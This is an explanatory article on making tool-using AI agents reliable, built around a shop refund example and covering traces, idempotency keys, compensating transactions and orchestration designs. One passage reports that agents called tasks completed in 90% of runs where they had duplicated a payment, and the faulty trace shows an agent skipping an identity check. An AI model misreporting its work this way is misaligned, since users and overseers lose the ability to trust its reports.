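# Reliability and control of AI agents that combine actions into new procedures

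## How an agent builds a procedure out of separate actions

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with ordinary software. The model produces text, and the software, which engineers call the harness, reads it, carries out any requested action and returns the result. The model then produces more text. Each action runs one named function, or tool, with particular arguments. Most tools do something small, such as look up an order, run a search or send an email.

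Programmers have always assembled complicated systems from small routines like these. Varoquaux (2025) observes in *AI agents that use tools* that a programmer has to specify every step in advance, while an agent starts from a goal and produces the steps itself. Because the agent creates the procedure as it runs, it can handle cases nobody foresaw, but nobody has tested the exact sequence before it acts on real accounts.

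### Origins of the loop

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a language model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The model alternated free-text "thoughts" with actions, and the software appended each action's result to the text that the model was continuing, so a second search could build on the first. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more pages, the method got 27.4% exactly right, slightly more than actions without thoughts (25.7%) but less than reasoning without lookups (29.4%). On a text game of household tasks, it beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points.

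A few months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to call tools such as a calculator and a calendar. They let the model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. After training on these calls, the model scored 40.4 on one set of arithmetic problems, compared with 14.8 when its calls were switched off. But Toolformer could not chain tools, because its training calls were independent of one another and so included no examples of one tool's output becoming the next tool's input. The experiments also allowed at most one call per question. The model could not, for example, find out which club a footballer plays for today by first getting the date and then asking about that date. A procedure needs each result to inform the next choice, as it does in the ReAct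 loop. Later in 2023, Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, began storing the procedures it had written so that it could reuse them.

Researchers dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced its performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to the original explanation, but it matters less for the loop itself. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, still describe the loop as the dominant design, and developers now also train their models on tool use instead of relying on a few examples.

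*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in research from whether a model can make one valid tool call to whether it can coordinate many tools over a long run and recover from failures. Albayaydh and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

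### One cycle, step by step

Take an online shop whose customer-service agent has five tools.

| Action | Arguments | Result | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | email address | customer number | nothing |
| `verify_identity` | customer number, PIN | match or no match | nothing |
| `get_order` | order number | owner, items, prices | nothing |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount | confirmation | pays the customer's card, updates the order record |
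| `send_email` | customer number, text | confirmation | a message leaves the shop |

A customer, Dana, writes that the kettle in order 7719 arrived cracked. At some point the agent has to look at the order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* documents the cycle for the company's Claude models, and applied to the shop it runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model Dana's message, together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
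2. The model produces a structured request containing an identifier, the name `get_order` and the argument 7719. Nothing has yet happened in the shop's systems.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the code behind `get_order`.
4. The harness labels the output with the same identifier and sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the request and its result at the end.
5. The model, with the order details in its context (the text from which it continues), produces either another request or a closing message. If it is a request, the harness goes back to step 3.

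The model never runs anything itself. It sees only a tool's description and results, not its code, so good code can't make up for a vague description or an uninformative result. Each request has an identifier because one response can contain several requests, and the harness has to match each result to its request.

If the order database is down, or the model has left out the order number, the harness can return an error message instead of a result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

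The loop ends when a response contains no request for the harness to run. Usually the model has produced its final answer, but the response may instead have hit a length limit, or the model may have refused to go on. A run can stop after the refund and before the email, so the end of the loop is poor evidence that the task is complete.

Many designs add a check between steps 2 and 3. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) includes this check in its definition of an agent, in which the model proposes an action, a validator examines it, and the tool runs only after that.

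### A correct trace and a faulty one

A trace is the recorded sequence of actions, arguments and results in one run. Dana's order contains a kettle at €40 and a set of cups at €25. The shop's rules allow a refund only after an identity check and only for the damaged item. The same agent might produce either of the following two traces after the same message.

| Step | Correct trace | Faulty trace |
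|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer`(Dana's address) → C118 | `find_customer`(Dana's address) → C118 |
| 2 | `verify_identity`(C118, PIN) → match | `get_order`(7719) → C118; kettle €40, cups €25, total €65 |
| 3 | `get_order`(7719) → C118; kettle €40, cups €25, total €65 | `issue_refund`(7719, €65) → refunded |
| 4 | `issue_refund`(7719, €40) → refunded | `send_email`(C118, "We have refunded €65") → sent |
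| 5 | `send_email`(C118, "We have refunded €40") → sent | |

The faulty run skipped the identity check and refunded the total instead of the price of the kettle, yet every action in it succeeded. The log contains no error, the email matches the payment, and whoever wrote the message is unlikely to complain.

Albayaydh and colleagues list seven recurring kinds of tool-call error from an earlier benchmark, and this trace has two of them: too few calls and a wrong argument value. Some of the other five are easier to catch. A harness that compares each request with the tool's description will reject an invented function name, or a word where a number belongs. It would miss both errors in this trace, because €65 is a valid amount and the skipped identity check produced no request to inspect.

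### Code that executes and a model that samples

The two traces come from a system with two layers, and Xu and colleagues give each layer one line of notation. The first is the choice of an action:

> aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, mₜ )

Here hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, mₜ is whatever the agent holds in memory, and π is the model, which assigns a probability to every action it could request next. The sign ~ means that aₜ is a draw from those probabilities. The second line is the execution of that action, a tool d with arguments u:

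> ( fₜ, sₜ₊₁ ) ← Exec( d, u; sₜ )

The tool takes the current state of the world, sₜ, and produces feedback fₜ and a new state. For the shop's tools, this second line is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If nothing outside the run changes the shop's data, all the randomness in the system comes from the first line.

Suppose that, after reading the order, the model assigns a 97% probability to a refund of €40 and a 3% probability to a refund of €65. Out of a thousand customers with Dana's problem, about thirty will get the wrong amount even though the refund tool works correctly. Repairing the tool or testing it further will not change that number.

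Always taking the most probable continuation, instead of sampling, makes an agent's choice more repeatable but not necessarily right, and trivial differences in the input can still change it. Schick and colleagues used a similar method and found that Toolformer was often sensitive to the exact wording of a question when deciding whether to call a tool. Toolformer was small by present standards, but a larger model can have the same problem, because two customers with the same complaint will phrase it differently, and fixing the output for each phrasing does not make the outputs agree.

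### Four properties of an action

Engineers describe actions with four words that are easy to run together, partly because all of them sound like "safe".

An action is **deterministic** if it always gives the same result for the same arguments and the same state of the world. For example, `get_order` is deterministic even if it returns something different tomorrow because somebody has changed the order.

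An action is **idempotent** if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2021), a web standard, applies the same distinction to requests sent to a server. Under the standard, only the intended effect has to be the same, so the reply to a repeated request may differ. Idempotence is useful for retries because software can send the request again if the connection drops before the reply arrives.

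An action is **reversible** if whoever runs the system can undo its effects with another action. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) described a class of "real" actions that nothing can undo, such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings. Often the best remedy is compensation, as when an employer makes up an underpayment with a second payment. Compensation corrects the accounts, but *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* points out that the resulting state may differ from the one that would have existed without the original mistake.

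An action is **atomic** if either all of its changes take effect or none do. The standard example is a bank transfer, which must never debit one account without crediting the other. Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, also require that the user always know which outcome occurred.

None of these properties guarantees the others. The table below shows this with five versions of the refund tool. Each of the last four differs from the first in exactly one property.

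| Version of `issue_refund` | Deterministic | Idempotent | Reversible | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the card, then updates the order record | yes | no | no | no |
| The same, with a request key | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gives store credit that the shop can cancel, then updates the record | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pays the card and updates the record in one transaction | yes | no | no | yes |
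| Pays the card with a random bonus of up to €5, then updates the record | no | no | no | no |
| Store credit, request key, one transaction | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first version is only deterministic. A second identical call pays Dana another €40, and the shop can only ask for the money back because it cannot withdraw it from the card. If a colleague has archived the order, the payment goes out but the update then fails, so the order record does not show the refund. Determinism does not prevent this half-finished result, which will recur every time this version runs with the same arguments and the same archived order.

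The request key in the second version is standard in payment systems. The caller attaches a unique string to the request, and the server treats any later request with the same string as a retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of the company's interface saves the first response and returns it for retries, even if it was a server error. The key prevents a repeated call from paying twice, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover, and the payment and the order record can still fail to match.

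Unlike the other three, reversibility can't be determined by reading the code. Whether the shop can cancel store credit depends on its terms of sale and on whether Dana has already spent the credit.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, also has separate labels for read-only, destructive and idempotent tools. It has no label for deterministic or atomic tools. The standard treats its labels as hints, because a tool's author sets them and can get them wrong or lie.

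The four properties do not guarantee a correct result. The last version in the table has all four, but if the model requests €65 without an identity check, it will reliably credit €65 once to whoever is writing, and the records will agree. The shop can cancel the credit, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. The first version has only one of the properties, yet it does the right thing if the agent checks who is asking and then calls it once, for €40, on an order that is not archived.

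Database engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. Haerder and Reuter note that a completed database transaction is correct by definition, so one that contains faulty data stays in force until someone runs another transaction to counter it. Gray estimated that even with perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in a hundred would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error. The faulty refund contains one error of each kind, and in the shop the model does the data entry.

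## Defining actions that can be combined and retried

A developer can decide which actions the model is able to request and which requests the code will refuse, but cannot decide in advance which action the model will request. Engineers record these decisions in a contract, which states what must be true before an action runs and what will be true afterward.

### A full contract for `issue_refund`

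An agent that has to use the refund tool in a chain, and sometimes retry it, needs a definition that specifies much more than an order number and an amount.

| Part | Contract |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pays money back to the card that paid for an order, for items that arrived damaged. Not for late or cancelled orders. |
| Arguments from the model | `order_number`: integer, such as 7719. `items`: line numbers from `get_order`, such as [1]. `amount_cents`: integer, such as 4000 for €40. |
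| Argument from the harness | `request_key`: one string for each combination of complaint, order and items. |
| Before | `verify_identity` has returned a match for the order's owner in this run. The order is not archived. The amount is no more than the price of the listed items, less earlier refunds. |
| After | The card has received exactly one payment of this amount under this key, and the order record shows it. |
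| Returns | `refund_id` (string), `amount_cents` (integer), `status` (always "paid"). |
| Errors: nothing paid | `IDENTITY_NOT_VERIFIED`: call `verify_identity` first. `AMOUNT_TOO_HIGH`: states the maximum for these items. `ORDER_ARCHIVED`: pass the case to staff. |
| Errors: money may have moved | `PAID_NOT_RECORDED`: repeat with the same key to finish the record. `OUTCOME_UNKNOWN`: do not start a new refund; check with `get_refund`. |
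| Checking | `get_refund` lists the payments for an order, at most five seconds out of date. A request may take up to two minutes to run. |
| Repeating | Idempotent for 24 hours under the same key. |
| Undoing | Not reversible. No action available to the agent recovers the money. |

The `items` argument matters most because it lets the code compare the amount with the price of the kettle and reject a request for €65. With only an order number and an amount, that request looked valid. The identity condition prevents the other mistake in Dana's faulty trace. But a model can still refund €65 by listing both the kettle and the cups, because the shop's database doesn't record which item arrived cracked.

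These conditions only help if code enforces them. The Model Context Protocol's tool labels are only hints, and they fit refunds badly. The standard describes non-destructive tools as making "only additive updates", and a refund arguably just adds a payment and a line in a record. A shop could honestly label its refund tool non-destructive even though nobody can take the money back. Leaving the label out is safer, because the standard treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and not idempotent.

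An entry for reversibility should name the action that does the reversing, because an agent without access to that action cannot undo anything.

An argument's type doesn't fully specify how to use it. A type can require a string for a date without settling whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", and it doesn't specify when to include an optional field. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) recommended adding one to five realistic example calls to a tool's definition. In the company's internal testing, examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Anthropic did not give the size of the test or describe its tasks, so the result is a reason to try examples but a weak basis for predicting how much they will help. Anthropic also advised developers to document return formats so that a model can write code to process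 a result before the tool returns it.

### Error messages that name the fault

Error messages get less attention than arguments, but the evidence for taking trouble over them is better. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks with working tools and one correct answer each, then broke the tools in one of five ways:

- the tool no longer matched its documentation;
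- arguments got lost or altered on the way to it;
- it timed out or crashed;
- its result arrived in an unexpected format;
- several sources were incomplete or disagreed.

Every task kept at least one route to the right answer, such as a retry or a second source, but the best of twelve models solved only 51.3% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Models did best with odd formats (58% on average) and worst with lost or altered arguments (26%). Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are probably out of date.

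After the first failed call, the models most often called the same tool again. To find out whether they lacked time or information, Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and gave five models a second chance after a failure. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which recovered most of the loss caused by the faults. The researchers could identify the faults exactly because they had introduced them, while real tools often can't identify their own. But when the refund code stops because the order is archived, the cause is available, and a bare "server error" leaves it out.

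A specific error also lets the harness choose a suitable response. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) matched the recovery to the type of failure, for instance by repairing a malformed argument and retrying only after a timeout. With one recovery attempt allowed, this method completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries. They tested it on faults they had injected, so the gap would probably be narrower for unfamiliar failures.

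The results of Tian and colleagues also varied with the number of tools that a task involved.

| Tools in the task | Number of tasks | Mean accuracy of the twelve models | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite (best overall) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 104 | 42% | 57.7% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 829 | 39% | 51.5% | 46.1% |
| 5 or more | 173 | 34% | 46.2% | 42.2% |

All twelve models did worse in the last group than in the first, though some only slightly. The kind of fault and the dependencies between calls also matter, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. But it fits the expectation that every extra call is another chance to mishandle a fault, which is one reason to make each action do more.

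### Many small actions or a few larger ones

The shop could replace its five tools with a single `handle_complaint`, or split `issue_refund` into one tool that pays and another that updates the record. Larger actions leave the model fewer choices but need more complicated arguments. Smaller actions make each call simple, but the model has to pick and order them correctly.

In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off by offering models the same underlying functions as eight to ten small tools, four task-level tools, two tools (one for reading and one for making changes) or a single tool. Nine models attempted 81 scenarios three times with each set of tools. Task completion was highest with the four task-level tools, 16.4% higher than with the small tools and 33.6% higher than with the single tool. In one scenario, setting up a house's night-time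 security took eight calls with the small tools, three with the four task-level tools and five with the single tool, which the model had to call again for each operation. When the models had only the single tool, they finished 28.2% of runs without calling it.

All nine models were small enough to run on local hardware, with at most 20.9 billion parameters, and a longer list should cause larger models fewer problems. The number four also depends on how well the researchers grouped the functions. I expect the general pattern to carry over better than the exact number. *CIPO* (2026) compared composite actions with single ones at the same points in a task and found that the better choice varied by step: the composite was better in 37% of cases, the single action was better in 21%, and there was little difference in the rest.

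In GitLab's *Agentic Tool Development*, the data team's working rule is that each skill (a saved set of instructions for an agent) has one purpose, and larger skills call smaller ones. For the shop, a reasonable test for merging two steps is whether the model has anything to decide between them. It has nothing to decide between paying the card and updating the record, so they belong in one action. Reading the order and issuing the refund should stay separate, because the model must work out in between which item Dana means. A drawback of merging is that an action with more steps has more places to stop halfway.

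### Finding one action among hundreds

A company that connects its agent to several services can easily end up with hundreds of tools. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models from 2024 and early 2025 picked the right tool about 98% of the time from a list of ten and 88% from a list of a hundred. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools. Tool definitions also use up tokens (word fragments) before the user has asked for anything. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens of definitions for 58 tools.

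Tool search keeps most definitions out of the model's context. The model starts with a search tool and a few common actions, searches when a task requires others, and receives the full definitions of three to five matches. In internal tests that Anthropic published in November 2025, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Errors fell by similar proportions, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

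Later tests by others are less encouraging. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, loaded 4,027 tools into Anthropic's tool search and made 25 everyday requests, such as sending an email. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests with pattern matching and 16 with keyword ranking. Microsoft tested its own tool search on three sets of requests, and the top ten results included between 40% and 46% of the relevant tools.

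*DynamicMCPBench*, an academic test by Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), separates two problems with a large tool catalogue: irrelevant tools can distract a model, and a search can miss the tools it needs. One model solved 44% of 150 tasks when given about eight tools, including the necessary ones. Given all 1,168 tools, it solved 36%, so distraction lowered its success rate by eight points. With eight tools chosen by a search, it solved only 24%, because the search found every necessary tool for just 48% of the tasks. Across all conditions and models, only one of the 1,905 attempts that lacked necessary tools succeeded. Showing the model 32 search results instead of eight raised its success rate to about 37%.

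These results don't refute Anthropic's figures, because Arcade did not measure whether Claude finished any tasks, and Kamiński and colleagues used a different search, which ran once on the opening request, while Claude writes its own queries as it works. But nobody outside the company has repeated its comparison, and in the one academic test that included the full list of tools, search at best matched showing the full list. A developer should measure how often the search finds the necessary tools before relying on it. Actions that the rules require, such as `verify_identity`, should always stay loaded. The shop has only five tools, so it doesn't need search.

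### A refund that succeeds while the agent sees a timeout

Suppose the shop still runs its first version of `issue_refund`, without a key. The harness sends the request for €40, and the payment company pays Dana. Then the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness reports a timeout, the model reasonably tries again, and Dana receives €80.

A timeout can mean at least three things: the request never ran, it ran but the reply was lost, or it is still waiting in a queue. The agent sees the same message in all three cases.

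The obvious remedy is to check whether the action worked before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) does this with a wrapper around the tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a read-only check of the postcondition, the state that should hold if the action worked. The check returns yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if the result is no. The check has to cover the whole postcondition. If Dana had already received €10 back on the same order, a check for any refund would return yes even if the €40 refund had never been sent.

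They tested the wrapper with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times, for 300 runs in all. At the highest fault level, where timeouts alone had a 35% probability, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The success rate on the first task rose from 64% to 100%, while on the second it was already 96% without the wrapper.

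The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in all six settings, but by its own figures two narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper (80% success against 72%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not repeating actions without checking, and it is unclear how much retrying adds.

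### Why checking is not enough, and what keys add

Li (2026) ran a much larger test in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, with nine recent models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs. A ledger recorded every effect, so a duplicate counted even if the agent later corrected it. When an action had run and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had run even without a wrapper. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

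Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the second case. Any policy that always gets Dana her refund within ten minutes when the first request never ran must send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed for an hour, every check before it runs gives the same answer as if it had been lost, so the policy sends the same second request and Dana is paid twice.

Waiting before the check helps if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes resulted in exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%. This is why the refund contract states how long a request may take to run.

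An idempotency key, such as the shop's request key, makes it safe to retry without knowing what happened to the earlier attempt, because the payment company executes only one of the attempts that carry the key. Li tested four models with the services' original contracts, which allowed keys on few actions, and again with keys available on every action that needed one.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, original contracts | Duplicates, keys available |
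|---|---|---|---|
| Ran, but the reply was lost | timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Ran, but the server reported an error | server error | 21% | 6% |
| Ran later | timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch ran | timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | success | 74% | 7% |

No check would help in the last row, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to look.

The models attached keys in 98% of these runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from runs in which the first attempt had no key or the retry used a new one. The harness should therefore create the key, save it before sending the request, and reuse it for every attempt. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that saving the key on the shop's side is not enough, because the receiving service also has to recognise repeats.

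Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a time interval. A retry in the next interval therefore gets a new key, and the payment can be made twice. Two legitimate refunds of €12.50 for two broken cups can also get the same key, so that only one is paid. The shop instead computes its key from the complaint, the order and the item lines. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) requires a key for every action that changes something, and by default these keys expire after 24 hours. An agent that resumes a case after a long weekend therefore has to check the payment records first.

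Harnesses can increase duplicate executions in two ways. Many network libraries silently retry after a timeout, and in Li's test such retries cut the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate happened before the model received any response. In another condition, the harness sent the model a message saying that the harness would verify before any repeat. One strong model then relied on the promised check instead of asking a human operator for help, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

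Users can't count on hearing about any of this. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Undoing the steps that did succeed

Keys make a single action safe to repeat, but they don't help when the third action in a chain fails permanently and the first two have already taken effect. Suppose the shop sends replacements for broken goods. The agent reserves a new kettle, gives Dana €5 of store credit for the trouble, and then finds that no courier delivers to her address.

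Database researchers met this problem with long transactions that held up other users' transactions. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, so that other work can run between them. Each step that may need undoing has a compensating transaction, such as C₁ for T₁. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. In Dana's case, it cancels the credit and then releases the kettle.

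A saga is weaker than a single atomic transaction because others can see its intermediate states. While the agent looked for a courier, another customer may have found the kettle out of stock and bought one elsewhere. Releasing the reserved kettle doesn't recover that sale.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the pattern to agents. It records each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies on other steps, then uses this record to run the compensations in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action and fill in its arguments, so the recovery is open to the same mistakes as the original run. The objection seems right to me, at least for a fixed set of tools, because the shop's developers know in advance that `cancel_credit` undoes `give_credit`, and the harness can save the credit's number when the agent issues the credit.

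A compensating action can also fail. Dana may have spent the credit, the agent may lack permission to cancel it, or the connection may drop during the cancellation. Compensating actions therefore need their own contracts and keys.

### When nothing can undo the action

No compensating action can restore the earlier state after a card refund or a sent email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand into those that the system can compensate fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 research works it coded.

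The easiest precaution is to put the irreversible action as late as possible. If the agent books the courier before it emails Dana that a kettle is on its way, a failed booking leaves nothing to retract. Sometimes the developer can also split an irreversible action into two steps, the first of which is harmless. The agent drafts the email or queues the refund for an hour, and ordinary code completes the action unless somebody cancels it. Where that delay is unacceptable, a person can approve the action first.

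The agent still needs a rule for timeouts on irreversible actions that accept no key. If the check finds the payment, the agent can carry on. Otherwise, it should not retry unless the service guarantees that the first request can no longer run. In Li's runs with delayed requests, agents that never sent a second request ended with exactly one execution in all but 1% of 84 cases. But if the first request had been lost, not retrying would have left the job undone. A person with access to the payment company's records should therefore check whether the first request went through. Until then, the agent should tell Dana that the shop is checking her refund, and the order record should show the refund's status as unknown.

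## Deciding who sets the order of actions: the model, its code or a fixed workflow

The refund contract blocks a payment that comes before the identity check, but the model or a developer still has to put the check first. The model can choose each action after seeing the last result, write a plan beforehand, or write a program beforehand. A developer can instead write the sequence in advance and leave the model a few questions to answer along the way. The table compares these four designs using the example of Dana's cracked kettle.

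| Design | Who sets the order | Model responses needed | What a reviewer can read before the first action | If the order is archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | the model, one action at a time | 6 | tool definitions and instructions | the model reads the error and chooses what to do |
| Plan first | the model, several actions at a time | 3 | the plan, as far as the order lookup | the plan stops and the model writes a new one |
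| Program | the model, in code | 2 | the whole program | the program follows a branch for this case, or stops and returns the error to the model |
| Fixed workflow | a developer | 2 | the whole workflow and the answers it accepts | the workflow passes the case to staff |

### Step by step

This is the ReAct loop. Dana's refund takes five actions and a closing message, so the harness calls the model six times. Each response is a separate random sample, and most responses determine both the next action and its arguments. According to *FlowScout* (2026), two runs of such an agent on the same request can differ in how they divide the task, which tools they use and in what order, and when they stop.

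The number of turns also depends on the model. In *Delegent* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol needed 84 turns for a typical coding task because it kept editing, testing and fixing, while Claude Opus 5.5 planned first and needed 18.

A reviewer has no sequence to inspect before the run, but the agent can respond to almost anything that happens during it. If Dana writes halfway through that she gave the wrong order number, the agent can look up the other order. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) cites corrected inputs like this as a reason to prefer the loop to a fixed graph of steps.

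### Plan first

Here the model lists the actions before any of them runs, and later steps refer to earlier results through placeholders such as "the customer number from step 1". The refund is awkward to plan this way because the model can't fill in the kettle's line number and price from an order it hasn't seen. The first plan therefore has to end with `get_order`. The model then writes a second plan for the payment and the email, followed by a closing message.

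A reviewer can confirm that the first plan includes the identity check, but the amount appears only in the second plan. If an action fails, the harness can send the results so far to the model and ask for a new plan, but only if it detects the failure. If it treats `OUTCOME_UNKNOWN` as an ordinary result, the next planned step will email Dana to confirm a refund that may not have happened.

### A program that calls the tools

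The model might write this program for Dana, with EMAIL and PIN standing for what she typed:

```
customer = find_customer(EMAIL)
if verify_identity(customer, PIN) != "match":
    print("identity check failed")
else:
    order = get_order(7719)
    found = [x for x in order.items if "kettle" in x.name.lower()]
    if len(found) == 1:
        refund = issue_refund(7719, [found[0].line], found[0].price_cents)
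        if refund.status == "paid":
            send_email(customer, "We have refunded your kettle.")
        print(refund)
    else:
        print(order.items)
```

The model writes the program in one response and, after reading the program's output, writes the closing message in another. This takes fewer responses than the loop but no fewer decisions. The model still decides whether to include the identity check and can leave it out by mistake, as it can in the loop. However, all these decisions are written down before anything runs, so a person can read them and software can check details such as types. The program also requests the same actions whenever it receives the same data.

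The program searches for the word "kettle" instead of having the model judge which item Dana means. If the shop lists the product as a "water boiler", the search finds nothing, and the program prints the items so that the model can take over. It does this only because the model wrote that branch. A version that refunded the first match without counting the matches would pay Dana €6 if a €6 kettle descaler were listed before the kettle in the order.

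### A fixed workflow

In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the whole sequence, and the model handles two steps. First, it turns Dana's message into a form with an order number, a type of complaint and a description of the item. Ordinary code then finds the customer, checks the PIN and reads the order. Next, the model picks the order line that fits the description, or returns "unclear". Code looks up the price of that line, pays that amount and sends a standard email.

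The model can still pick the cups instead of the kettle, but it can't skip the identity check or make up an amount. The shop can also test both questions on old complaints before the workflow handles a real one.

However, the workflow handles only the cases its developer thought of. If Dana would rather have a replacement than her money back, and the form has no entry for replacements, the case goes to staff. A step-by-step agent with a suitable tool could have sent her a new kettle.

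### Anthropic's travel-budget example

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the program design as "programmatic tool calling". Anthropic's announcement uses the example of finding out which members of an engineering team exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The model has separate tools to list the team, return a person's expenses and return the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people with 50 to 100 expense lines each. If the model requests every call directly, more than 2,000 expense lines end up in its context, and it has to add them up in text.

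With programmatic calling, the model writes a short Python program that fetches the list of team members, looks up the budget once for each job level and fetches all 20 people's expenses in parallel. The program adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with the budget and prints only the names and totals of people who went over. It runs in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call until the result arrives. The tool results go to the program, so the model receives only the two or three names and totals it prints.

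Anthropic's example program adds up every line that the expense tool returns, without checking that the expense was for travel. If the tool also returned software purchases, the program could report people as over their travel budget when they weren't, and it would do so on every run. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading one line of code, which is much easier than finding it in a model's own arithmetic over 2,000 expense lines.

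In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, the method reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose much less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that Anthropic calls GIA. The method is therefore useful mainly for saving tokens and time.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, gives more detail on where the savings occur. On a project-management test with 75 tools, the method reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. Those conversations need only one or two calls per turn, and a program doesn't reduce the number of model responses when the model has to consider each result before making the next call. Dana's refund is much more like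 these conversations than like the travel budget.

The documentation also warns that if a tool takes longer than about four minutes to return, the waiting call raises a timeout inside the program. Claude typically retries the call, which could repeat an action such as a refund. A refund that waits for a manager's approval could easily take that long, so it needs an idempotency key or a direct call.

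*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as programs with direct calls on 14 models and 309 tasks. Programs did at least as well on 11 models, but their average over all 14 was slightly lower (77.0% against 78.6%). Three older OpenAI models accounted for the shortfall because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python could not run. Among the other 11 models, programs averaged 82.3% and direct calls 78.0%. The tools only repeated their arguments back, so the test measured whether models fill in calls correctly, not whether they handle the results.

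The same researchers found that using a program had a clearer advantage when one request needed many independent calls. When Claude Sonnet 5 made the calls directly, it completed them all for up to 70 items but never for 100. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 either way.

### Comparisons that favour constrained designs

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested models on 20 questions about two Java projects, such as how a user's input reaches a database call. Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own query language, supplied the answers. In the constrained design, the model filled in a form with a few fixed fields, and handwritten code turned the form into a query. In the agent design, the model could take up to ten steps and had five tools, including one for custom queries.

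With the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the form got 58.3% of attempts right, a third design in which the model wrote the query itself got 43.3%, and the agent got 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the form and never solved a task that the form could not.

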